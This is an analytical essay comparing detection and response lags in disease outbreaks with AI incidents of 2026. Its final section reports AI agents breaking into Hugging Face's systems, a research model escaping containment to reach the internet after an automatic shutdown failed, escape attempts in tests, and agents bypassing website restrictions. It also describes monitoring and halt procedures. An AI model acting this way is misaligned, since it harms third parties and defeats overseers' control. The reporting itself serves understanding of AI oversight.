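Studies of vaccination suggest that the perceived likelihood of getting a disease predicts whether people get vaccinated better than its perceived severity does. In *Meta-analysis of the Relationship Between Risk Perception and Health Behavior* (2007), Brewer, Chapman and colleagues pooled 34 studies with almost 16,000 participants. Vaccination had a correlation of 0.26 with perceived likelihood and 0.16 with perceived severity. Neither correlation is strong, as likelihood would account for about 7 per cent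 of the differences between people and severity for about 3 per cent.

Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,591 Americans for *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States*. People's estimate of their own chance of catching the virus was the best predictor of whether they kept their distance and washed their hands. On average, they thought they were less likely to catch it than other Americans were.

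During the SARS outbreak, people in Hong Kong greatly overestimated the death rate. Leung, Lam and colleagues (2003) interviewed 1,115 adults for *The impact of community psychological responses on outbreak control for severe acute respiratory syndrome in Hong Kong*. Only about a quarter thought they would be very likely to survive the disease, when its published case fatality rate was 2.8 per cent. About 30 per cent thought they were likely to catch it. The people most likely to take a full set of precautions saw a high risk but felt only moderately anxious.

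None of these surveys can show whether a deadlier disease makes a whole population more careful. If everyone in a city believes that Ebola kills, that belief can't explain why some residents avoid crowds and others don't, but it could still make all of them more cautious than they would be about influenza. Surveys within a single outbreak therefore tend to understate the effect of severity.

### When WHO declares an emergency

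Up to 2020, lethality did not determine how quickly WHO declared a PHEIC. Ebola and MERS are both highly lethal, but WHO was not quickest to declare one for either.

| Event | Time until a PHEIC |
|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | About 1 month after the first cases |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 30 days after WHO learned of the cluster |
| Zika, 2016 | 2 months after a regional alert |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Over 4 months after WHO's first notice |
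| Ebola in Congo, 2018–20 | Over 11 months after the outbreak began |
| MERS | Never, after ten meetings |

Most of these intervals come from *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020). They are measured from different starting points, so small differences between them mean little. But H1N1 prompted a declaration far sooner than Ebola did, even though it killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected. The committees seem to have given more weight to how far a disease might spread than to how deadly it is, which is reasonable for a warning about international risk.

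The committees did not apply their criteria consistently, however. Mullen and colleagues compared 66 committee statements with the three legal conditions for a PHEIC. One condition is that the event must be extraordinary. Gaps in knowledge helped H1N1 and Zika to qualify, but the committees never called MERS extraordinary, nor COVID-19 in its first weeks, although both viruses were new. Another condition is a risk of international spread, which the first Zika statement did not mention. In 2016 another committee advised against a PHEIC for yellow fever, although it saw such a risk and wanted more international support.

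The Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018 is the clearest example. The committee advised against declaring a PHEIC at its first three meetings. At the third, in June 2019, it called the outbreak extraordinary and accepted that cases in Uganda were international spread, but it still thought the three conditions for a PHEIC had not all been met. It also argued that formal recommendations would not improve the response, but whether they would is not one of the conditions.

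A month later the committee changed its mind, mainly because of a single case in Goma, a city of two million people on the Rwandan border. Congo already had about 2,500 cases, but Goma is a transport hub, so a case there increased the risk of spread. The committee also wanted the world to "take notice and redouble our efforts", according to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025).

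Ebola's frightening reputation may even have delayed the declaration. The committee debated what harm a PHEIC might do, and WHO's Director-General has worried that declarations lead to restrictions on travel and trade. Governments are more likely to impose these restrictions when a disease terrifies their voters, which may give WHO more reason to hesitate over frightening diseases.

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* extends the analysis to 101 statements, up to November 2023. The average statement grew from about 1,000 words before COVID-19 to about 3,000 afterwards. In 2022 the mpox committee became the first to discuss all three conditions in detail. It advised against a PHEIC, partly because few patients were severely ill. At the second meeting the Director-General declared one anyway, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee. Both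 studies examined only published statements, and the committees may have reasoned more consistently in private.

Part of the difficulty was that WHO could declare only a full emergency or none. Members of the COVID-19 committee complained about this in January 2020. During the negotiations that ended in 2024, governments considered an intermediate alert but did not adopt it, according to *To tier or not to tier*. They instead added the pandemic emergency, which does nothing for an outbreak that is still small.

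### Four Ebola cases in the United States

In the autumn of 2014, when Ebola had already killed thousands of people in West Africa, doctors diagnosed four cases in the United States. Thomas Eric Duncan, a visitor from Liberia, went to a Dallas hospital in late September, which sent him home with antibiotics. He came back by ambulance, tested positive and died on 8 October. Two of his nurses caught the virus and survived. The fourth patient, Craig Spencer, a doctor who had treated Ebola patients in Guinea, fell ill in New York on 23 October.

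The next day the governors of New York and New Jersey ordered a 21-day quarantine for returning health workers who had been in contact with Ebola patients. Kaci Hickox, a nurse who landed at Newark that day, spent the weekend in a tent outside a hospital although she tested negative. Maine, her home state, then tried to confine her to her house, but a judge refused to allow it because she had no symptoms. Many members of Congress demanded a ban on travellers from the affected countries, and most Americans agreed in polls.

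Quarantining people who felt well could achieve very little, because people with Ebola do not infect others before symptoms begin. The best argument for quarantine was that a tired doctor might overlook a slight fever. Daily temperature checks dealt with most of that risk, and even the people who shared a flat with Duncan while he was ill did not catch the virus. Three weeks of confinement could also deter volunteers from going to West Africa, where isolating patients would have done far more to protect Americans. The Dallas hospital had made the dangerous mistakes when it missed the diagnosis and did not protect its nurses.

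*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern. It argues that the way people and institutions pass on and interpret news of a hazard can make the public's response much larger than the hazard warrants. Ebola was a serious risk, but mostly to West Africans, and Americans responded most strongly in the places where the risk was lowest.

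### A short window for new policy

The alarm was also useful, because it led Congress to approve about 5.4 billion dollars in emergency funds for Ebola in December 2014, part of it for West Africa. WHO had declared a PHEIC in August, but the epidemic became an urgent domestic issue only when cases appeared in Dallas and New York.

Political scientists call such cases focusing events. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes them as sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. John Kingdon argues in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that they can open a brief window for new policy. Officials rarely have time to design a good policy while the window is open, so they tend to adopt one that somebody has already prepared. People who expect an AI accident to bring regulation rely on much the same idea.

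The revision of the International Health Regulations fits well with the view that frightening diseases get a faster response. WHO's member states asked for a revision in 1995, when the rules still covered only three diseases, and the work went slowly for years. Governments then saw during SARS what the old rules missed, and they adopted new ones in 2005. South Korea also changed its laws within months of the MERS outbreak.

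Policy windows are easy to identify in hindsight, because people remember the events that led to new laws and forget the others. The death of a Washington State dairy worker on 1 November 2026 was the first death WHO had linked to H5N1-infected cattle, but it changed the response very little. A disease whose deaths come late may never cause a single shocking event, or may cause one only when the virus is already widespread.

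### When fear fades before the disease does

Even when fear changes behaviour quickly, the change may not last. *Coupled Contagion Dynamics of Fear and Disease* (Epstein, Parker and colleagues, 2008) modelled fear as a second contagion that people can catch from the sick or from other frightened people. In a later version, *Triple contagion* (Epstein, Hatna and Crodelle, 2021), frightened people take precautions and infections fall. Their fear then fades with time and through contact with people who have recovered. They go out again while some people are still infected, starting a second wave that can be larger than the first. With an R0 of 2, about 66 per cent of the population eventually catches the disease, compared with 80 per cent if nobody is afraid.

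In *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model*, Kitson, Alexander and colleagues (2025) simulated the spread of disease and fear among 322 million Americans with homes, jobs and journeys. Two waves of infection were rare when fear spread only through personal contact, but became common when newspapers and broadcasters could also spread fear and later calm it. The simulations suggest that two waves occur only if fear first spreads faster than the disease and then fades faster than the disease does.

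When simulated people were certain to stay at home if frightened, media coverage cut the share of the population infected from around 60 per cent to just over 40. However, it raised the share from 7 to 19 per cent in one simulation where fewer people stayed at home but frightened people took strong precautions, probably because broadcasters reassured people too soon.

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, give a formula that links fear to lethality. In their model people react to the number of deaths each day, d, and while almost everyone is still susceptible the reproduction number is

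R = R0 / (1 + (d/c)^k)

Here c is the number of daily deaths at which people halve transmission, and k is how sharply they react. Deaths level off when R is one, which happens at

d = c × (R0 − 1)^(1/k)

If R0 is 3, k is 2 and c is 50 deaths a day in a population of ten million, deaths settle at about 71 a day. That means about 7,100 new infections a day if the IFR is 1 per cent, and about 710 if it is 10 per cent. A deadlier disease therefore infects fewer people before the population becomes equally careful. But the outbreak continues in both cases, because people relax whenever deaths fall below the level they tolerate.

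A delay between infection and death makes this worse. People who react to deaths are reacting to old infections, so they become careful and relax too late, and the epidemic swings up and down around the plateau. When Weitz and colleagues lengthened the average hospital stay before death from 7 to 28 days in their model, the swings became larger.

Real people relaxed even sooner than the model predicted. In most of the 17 American states that Weitz and colleagues examined, people began moving around more before daily deaths peaked in the spring of 2020. Washington and New York were the exceptions. Weitz and colleagues suggest that people had grown tired of distancing. Some may instead have been watching case counts, which peak earlier than deaths, and others may have felt safer because they now wore masks.

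## The outbreaks compared: what separates contained from uncontained

The table compares nine outbreaks to test whether the ones that looked deadliest at the time ended soonest, as they should have if fear decided which outbreaks get contained. Detection lag is the time from the first case, or from the virus's arrival in the country, until the virus was identified (for SARS and COVID-19, until WHO's alert). Response lag is the time from that point until measures began to work, or until the main measure started if its effect is hard to date.

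For Ebola, lethality here means the fatality figures officials had at the time. *The geography of waiting* (Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues, 2026) reports 29 deaths among the 49 West African cases known when WHO received its first notice. *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* gives WHO's fatality range for earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks as 30 to 50 per cent.

| Outbreak | Apparent lethality when decisions were made | Theta | Detection lag | Response lag | Outcome |
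|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | 2%, but many hospital staff gravely ill | Below 11% | 116 days | About 1 week in Hong Kong, over 5 in Beijing | Contained; 8,096 cases |
| MERS, South Korea, 2015 | High (37% worldwide to date) | Probably low | 9 days | About 10 days | Contained; 186 cases |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2013–16 | 59% | Near 0 | About 3 months | At least 6 months | Contained after more than 2 years; over 28,600 cases |
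| Ebola, Nigeria, 2014 | As in West Africa | Near 0 | Under a week | At most about 2 weeks | Contained; 20 cases |
| Ebola, Congo, 2026 | 30–50% | Near 0 | About 3 months | Over 6 months so far | Not contained; 12,550 cases by 2 December |
| Ebola, Uganda, 2026 | 30–50% | Near 0 | 6 days | 2 days | Contained; 20 cases |
| H5N1, Hong Kong, 1997 | 4 deaths in under 20 cases | Not relevant (caught from birds) | About 3 months | About 4 months | Contained locally; 18 human cases |
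| H5N1, US dairy herds, since 2024 | Mild in cows; about half of known human patients worldwide | Unknown in cattle | Up to 3 months | 1 month to cattle tests, over 8 to national milk testing | Not contained; over 1,200 herds |
| COVID-19 | 2–3% | 50–59% | 38 days | 78 days in England | Not contained |

How deadly an outbreak appeared is a poor guide to whether it was contained. Ebola looked about equally deadly in all four places, but total cases ranged from 20 to more than 28,600. SARS and COVID-19 also had similar published death rates early on.

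Theta, the share of transmission from people without symptoms, better explains the difference in containment, at least for SARS and COVID-19. Hong Kong brought transmission among the general public under control 124 days after the first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan. England locked down 116 days after the probable first COVID-19 infection in Wuhan. The two viruses had a similar R0 and had been spreading for about the same time, but only the COVID-19 virus spread mainly through people who felt well. A low theta did not guarantee containment, as the outbreak in Congo shows.

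The three fastest detections, in Uganda, Nigeria and South Korea, all involved a known virus brought in by a traveller, so the detection lag was counted only from the traveller's arrival. In the other six outbreaks, nobody was expecting the virus. Among those, COVID-19 had the shortest lag, 38 days, even though it looked about as mild as any of them. This doesn't fit well with the idea that deadlier diseases get noticed sooner. COVID-19 was noticed sooner partly because it grew so quickly. With a doubling time of 3.3 days, it doubled between 11 and 12 times in those 38 days, whereas Congo's outbreak doubled only about eight times in three months, so the short lag didn't mean a small outbreak.

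### Same virus, different outcome

Congo and Uganda confirmed the same virus on the same day. By 11 June Congo had 689 confirmed cases and Uganda 19, and by late September the totals were 7,890 and 20, according to *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*. The virus's reputation cannot explain this difference. But the comparison controls only for the virus, and the outbreaks differed in many other ways, including their size at discovery, the fighting in eastern Congo and the warning Uganda had received.

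The size of each outbreak at discovery may have mattered most at first. Uganda started with one patient, while Congo would have needed a list of more than 10,000 people on the day of the declaration to match Uganda's number of contacts per case. Even in peacetime, Congo would have struggled to use Uganda's method at that scale.

Two earlier outbreaks help to separate the effects of late detection and war. Uganda detected its 2022 outbreak about 43 days late, by Ugwu and colleagues' estimate, but still contained it. Of 43 early patients, 26 had first gone to private clinics with poor links to the surveillance system. Congo's 2018 epidemic involved both a delay of about three months and a war, but a vaccine was available and the epidemic ended. In 2026, Congo had a delay and a war but no vaccine. None of these factors alone seems sufficient to explain the failure to contain that outbreak.

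Uganda had also linked every confirmed case to a known chain of transmission, so its health ministry declared the outbreak over before the standard 42-day countdown had finished, as Xinhua's *Uganda declares end of Ebola outbreak* (2026) reported. These links did not prove that the outbreak was over, because investigators cannot link a case they have never found. However, no new case appeared, and WHO announced the end on 27 August. By contrast, most new patients in Congo that month were not on any contact list.

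The West African epidemic and Nigeria's outbreak make a similar comparison, since both were Ebola in 2014. Nigeria, like Uganda, had a warning and few contacts to trace.

A separate Congolese outbreak that year is a useful comparison because no traveller brought it from West Africa. It began in Inkanamongo when West Africa had fewer than 2,000 cases (Matson, Chertow and Munster, 2020, *Delayed recognition of Ebola virus disease*). Health authorities recognised it after 29 days and ended it within four months, with 66 cases, by which time West Africa had more than 15,000. Quick recognition was again only one of the advantages, since the area was remote and its doctors knew Ebola.

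Lethality did not guarantee a quick response even once officials knew about an outbreak. *Decreased Ebola Transmission after Rapid Response to Outbreaks in Remote Areas, Liberia* covers nine outbreaks in remote communities in the second half of 2014, at the height of international alarm. A median of 32 days passed between the health ministry learning of an outbreak and the first day of intervention. In Jenewonde, a community of about 800 people, it took 58 days. Thirty-five people there caught the virus and 91 per cent of them died. Everyone involved knew how dangerous Ebola was, but the response teams were overstretched and the villages were hard to reach.

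### Chickens and cows

H5N1 allows a different comparison because its severity varies between animals, and it is more severe in chickens than in cattle. Hong Kong culled its chickens, but American officials have never ordered a mass cull of cattle. Identifying the virus took about as long in both cases, so detection speed does not explain the different responses.

Much else differed between Hong Kong in 1997 and the United States in 2024. Hong Kong had few farms and four patients had died, while the American dairy industry spans the country and no American had yet died of H5N1. A closer comparison is within the United States, where officials slaughter infected poultry flocks but let infected cows recover. The country, the period and the danger of the virus adapting to people are the same in both cases. The difference is that culling chickens costs the farmer little, while culling cows costs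 a lot.

This suggests that severity makes governments more willing to use force, though largely by reducing what they lose by using it. It is weak evidence about the effect of fear of a human pandemic, because that fear would be equally justified whether the virus adapted in cattle or poultry.

### Why nine outbreaks cannot settle it

Severe illness frightens officials, but it also makes cases easier to find, so a health service may contain a deadly disease quickly even if officials are not afraid. If fear is what speeds containment, severity should help most after diagnosis, but if easier detection is the reason, severity should not help when a deadly disease starts with ordinary symptoms. Ebola in Guinea and Congo seems to fit the detection explanation better, although weak health services would have caused long delays with almost any disease.

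The more severe diseases in this group also tend to have a lower theta. SARS and Ebola made people very ill and spread mainly after symptoms began, while COVID-19 was mild in most people and often spread before symptoms. These outbreaks therefore don't show how the world would respond to a disease that was both lethal and infectious before symptoms, as an H5N1 virus that adapted to people might be.

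The effective sample is also smaller than nine, because Nigeria's outbreak came from the West African epidemic and Uganda's from the Congolese one. The four Ebola rows therefore describe only two independent events. All nine outbreaks are also famous, mostly because they grew large or threatened to. The median Ebola outbreak in Matson and colleagues' review had 60 cases, and hardly anyone outside the field remembers most of these outbreaks.

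### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

Larger collections of outbreaks are less affected by this selection. Matson and colleagues reviewed all 17 known outbreaks up to 2019 of Ebola virus, the most common of the species that cause Ebola. The median time from the first human case to recognition was 44 days, and half of the delays were between 28 and 70 days. The delay has hardly changed in 40 years. In 1976, when the virus was new to science and samples had to travel abroad, identification took 48 days. In eastern Congo in 2018 it took 92 days, although modern tests can give results within hours.

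Among 17 Ebola outbreaks, those detected later tended to be larger (rank correlation 0.77) and to last longer (0.56). Differences in lethality between diseases cannot explain this, because all 17 involved the same virus. But the correlation with duration arises partly because an outbreak's length includes the weeks before detection. Places that detect Ebola late may also be worse at fighting it.

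Investigators also search harder for the first case when an outbreak is large. In 2026 the first known suspected patient in Congo fell ill on 24 April, which would make the detection lag about three weeks. American officials then estimated a start around 1 April, as Think Global Health (2026) reported, and genetic sequencing later moved the estimated start to February. Small outbreaks seldom get that much attention, so their recorded delays may be too short. This alone could make delay and size appear related.

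Ugwu and colleagues compare four recent outbreaks of Ebola and its close relative Marburg virus:

| Outbreak | Detection delay | Final size | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, Marburg, 2024 | 19 days | 66 | 23% |
| Congo, Ebola, 2025 | 25 days | 64 | 70% |
| Uganda, Ebola, 2022 | 43 days | 164 | 47% |
| West Africa, Ebola, 2013–16 | 85 days | 28,616 | About 40% |

Outbreaks with longer delays were larger, apart from a trivial difference between the two smallest, but lethality did not follow the same order. Four outbreaks are too few to establish a relationship. The Congolese epidemic of 2026, with about three months' delay and more than 12,000 cases, would fit the pattern.

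Detection has become faster across all diseases. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) examined 347 outbreaks that WHO had reported. The median outbreak was discovered after 20 days, and the public learned of it after 32. The delay before discovery shrank by about 5.5 per cent a year and the delay before public notice by 2.5 per cent, though progress slowed after 2010. The median time to discovery was 27 days in Africa and five in the Western Pacific.

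The revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007, may have contributed little to the faster discovery of outbreaks. Discovery was faster after that date, but when Kluberg and colleagues tried other dividing years, the largest improvement came in 2005. Public notice did not become significantly faster after 2007. The memory of SARS is at least as plausible a cause of the faster discovery.

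### Seven days, one day, seven days

Kayiwa and colleagues applied the 7-1-7 target to Uganda. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify health authorities and seven days to complete the first response measures, which include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and protecting hospital staff. Public health specialists proposed the target in 2021, and WHO has since adopted it. Of the nine outbreaks above, only those in Uganda and Nigeria met the seven-day limit for detection, and South Korea missed it by two days.

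*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied that target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median times were six days to detect, less than one to notify and eight to respond. Only 11 events met all three targets. Health officials chose the events, so these figures are not national averages. An event also counts as detected when anyone first records it, which may be well before anyone identifies the disease. This is one reason six days looks so much better than Ebola's 44.

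Officials identified 41 obstacles to detection. The most common, accounting for 12 of them, was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Slow laboratory confirmation accounted for four. Obstacles to the response were more often practical, such as a lack of money, protective equipment or test results.

Two larger studies also allow a comparison by type of disease. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, although many lacked some of the dates. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) assesses 1,435 events in Thailand, half of which met the full target. In the table, "most dangerous diseases" means viral haemorrhagic fevers in the African and five-country data and, in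 the Thai data, 13 diseases that Thai law classes as dangerous.

| Place and measure | Most dangerous diseases | All events |
|---|---|---|
| Five countries, median days to detection | 6 | 6 |
| Five countries, median days to complete response | 3 | 8 |
| Africa, median days to detection | 9 | 8 |
| Africa, median days from detection to telling WHO | 1 | 3 |
| Thailand, detected within 7 days | 71% | 85% |
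| Thailand, response complete within 7 days | 99% | 83% |

In all three, health services responded faster to the most dangerous diseases once they had detected them, but they did not detect them sooner. African authorities took a median of two days to detect diseases spread by food and water, such as cholera, which starts suddenly and is familiar to local doctors. Even with statistical adjustment for country and year, they detected these diseases sooner than haemorrhagic fevers.

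The evidence for faster action is weaker. After the same adjustment, the difference in notification in the African data could be due to chance. In the five-country study, the slowest responses were to vaccine-preventable diseases, with a median of 31 days, perhaps because a vaccination campaign takes longer to organise than an isolation ward. Responses to COVID-19 and influenza took four days, only one day longer than responses to haemorrhagic fevers. Thai law requires officials to report a dangerous disease within three hours and investigate within 12, so these deadlines may explain their speed better than alarm does. Thailand's list of dangerous diseases also includes extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which develops slowly and may account for many of the late detections.

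### What severity buys

Severity seems to make governments more willing to spend money and to restrict people or destroy property. Beijing confined contacts to their homes during SARS, Hong Kong slaughtered its chickens, and Congress approved billions of dollars to fight Ebola after four American cases. But willingness is of little use without vehicles and staff, as in the Liberian villages.

There is much less evidence that severity determines whether anyone is looking for the disease. A doctor who has seen hundreds of malaria cases and no Ebola will probably treat a feverish patient for malaria. To detect the rarer disease, someone has to consider it and have a test for it, and both depend on decisions people made before the outbreak.

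A past outbreak can influence those decisions, as Uganda's earlier ones did, but frightened countries may invest in the wrong place. Matson and colleagues note that after the West African epidemic nearly every American state set up laboratory testing for Ebola, though the United States faced only an indirect threat. When the virus appeared in eastern Congo in 2018, health workers still had to send the first samples to Kinshasa. Matson and colleagues recommended wider use of GeneXpert machines, which hundreds of Congolese facilities already had for tuberculosis. By 2026 the laboratory in Bunia was using a GeneXpert machine, but with the cartridge that missed Bundibugyo virus.

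## AI incidents of 2026: what was noticed, how fast, and what was halted

AI companies can record every step their models take, so they should be able to detect an accident much faster than doctors detect a new virus. But in July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, took about nine days to discover that its models had broken into another company's systems. In September it detected a smaller incident within 15 minutes. Both incidents involved agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction.

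The table sets these two incidents beside a slow harm, the effect of chatbots on people in a mental health crisis.

| | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internet access, September 2026 | Chatbots and mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Around the weekend of 11 July | 20 September | Gradual, after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 |
| Detection | By 14 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | Within 15 minutes | Estimate published in October 2025 |
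| Stop | Two days after Hugging Face detected it | About two and a half hours after the alert | No general halt |
| Disclosure | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 25 September | October 2025 |
| Known harm | Break-in at one company, compromised accounts on four services | None reported | Deaths alleged in lawsuits |
| Response | Two-week pause of some training | Pause of most work on the strongest models until 1 October | Changes to models, parental controls, a delayed feature |

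### Nine days to find the source

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agent carried out thousands of actions, mostly looking through cybersecurity datasets. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

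OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after the announcement to ask about the effects of the attack, unaware that its own models had carried it out. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found signs of an attack inside its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel login details found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

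Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents responsible, so OpenAI's nine-day detection lag mattered most. It might have been shorter, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs of trouble.

An independent review covers little of this delay. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and they published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026). That week includes the attack, but not the warning signs of the preceding weeks or OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. For those, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own technical report.

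### The first pause

OpenAI stopped some work immediately. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one type at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

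The company cited the Hugging Face incident and evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability as its reasons. OpenAI had committed in its safety policy to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune (2026). The commitment depended on what a model could do, so it could apply before any harm occurred.

The Hugging Face incident probably affected the timing of the pause more than OpenAI's conclusion about Astra did. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of the pause to late July, and OpenAI did not reach that conclusion until 7 August. However, the two reasons are hard to separate, because OpenAI may have had evidence about Astra before August, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

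Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety for the first time. However, OpenAI had already stopped employees from using one model. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the model worked on long, open-ended tasks and behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access by 22 July.

The August announcement also introduced a rule for halting work. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Work is therefore meant to stop when the teams are in doubt, the reverse of how most governments treated COVID-19 in February 2020. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

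Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not pause. It argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This argument is hard to accept without more evidence, because Anthropic has admitted that its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

### Fifteen minutes to notice, hours to stop

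On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline gained limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

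The detection lag had fallen since July from nine days to a quarter of an hour. But the response lag was about ten times as long, and about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI had allowed its staff a month earlier.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which those models used tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, though the company announced it only on the 25th. OpenAI will not resume training the model involved and plans a new run in its place. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. That model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

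The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

In November OpenAI published stricter halt procedures. Training now takes place offline, and work should stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate system can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

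The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order to stop. The new system would have saved more than two hours in September if staff had decided at once to stop the run but could not find a way to do it. It would have saved little time if the run continued because they were still deciding. The automatic stop would help in either case, but an automatic stop also failed in September.

### A milder incident and a wider halt

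OpenAI stopped most work on its strongest models after the September incident, in which one agent had asked a chatbot for help with a research question. It did so even though it considered the Hugging Face attack worse. Hundreds of agents had worked together in that attack to break into another company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most severe the company had seen.

The most likely reason is that the September incident was a new failure. Kahn notes that it was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since it strengthened its defences in August. Most of the other incidents OpenAI disclosed in September had happened before those changes, so the company could hope it had already fixed the cause. This incident happened despite the new defences, which cast doubt on every other run that relied on them.

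OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls". WHO's Ebola committee reacted in much the same way to the single case in Goma in 2019. Both events were small, but each made a much larger one seem more likely.

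Public pressure is another possible reason for the pause. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, while lawmakers were calling for a slowdown. This could explain the timing of the announcement, but not why OpenAI also abandoned the model involved, which did little for its public image and must have wasted some of its work.

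### Tens of thousands of mild cases

These two incidents are a tiny fraction of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. The number includes failed attempts, and some incidents came from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave.

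The total is a poor measure of how dangerous the models are, because it depends on how many tests the companies run. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs of a test that it could complete only by escaping. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. Better monitoring will also raise the total even if the models' behaviour doesn't change, just as testing dairy workers with sore eyes finds more mild cases of H5N1.

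A backlog this large could still hide serious incidents, and some have taken months to come out. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the Australian authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. In another case, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a little-used German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the episode and acknowledged this only after the researchers published their findings.

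Late disclosure can matter even after a company has stopped the agent. Until they learn of an intrusion, website owners cannot check for damage or change passwords, and other developers cannot look for the same fault in their own systems. South Korean hospitals had the same problem when the government would not say where MERS patients had been treated. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

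### A harm without an accident

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to identify, and that small changes in method could change the figures considerably.

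The estimate does not show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. About one in 20 American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis for reasons unrelated to it. Some of them may get useful help from a chatbot. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use a chatbot, or who used different versions of it.

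By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, according to a New York Times investigation reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The company had introduced parental controls in September, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued it over his suicide. It also retrained its main model with advice from clinicians and reported that unsatisfactory answers in such conversations had fallen by at least 65 per cent.

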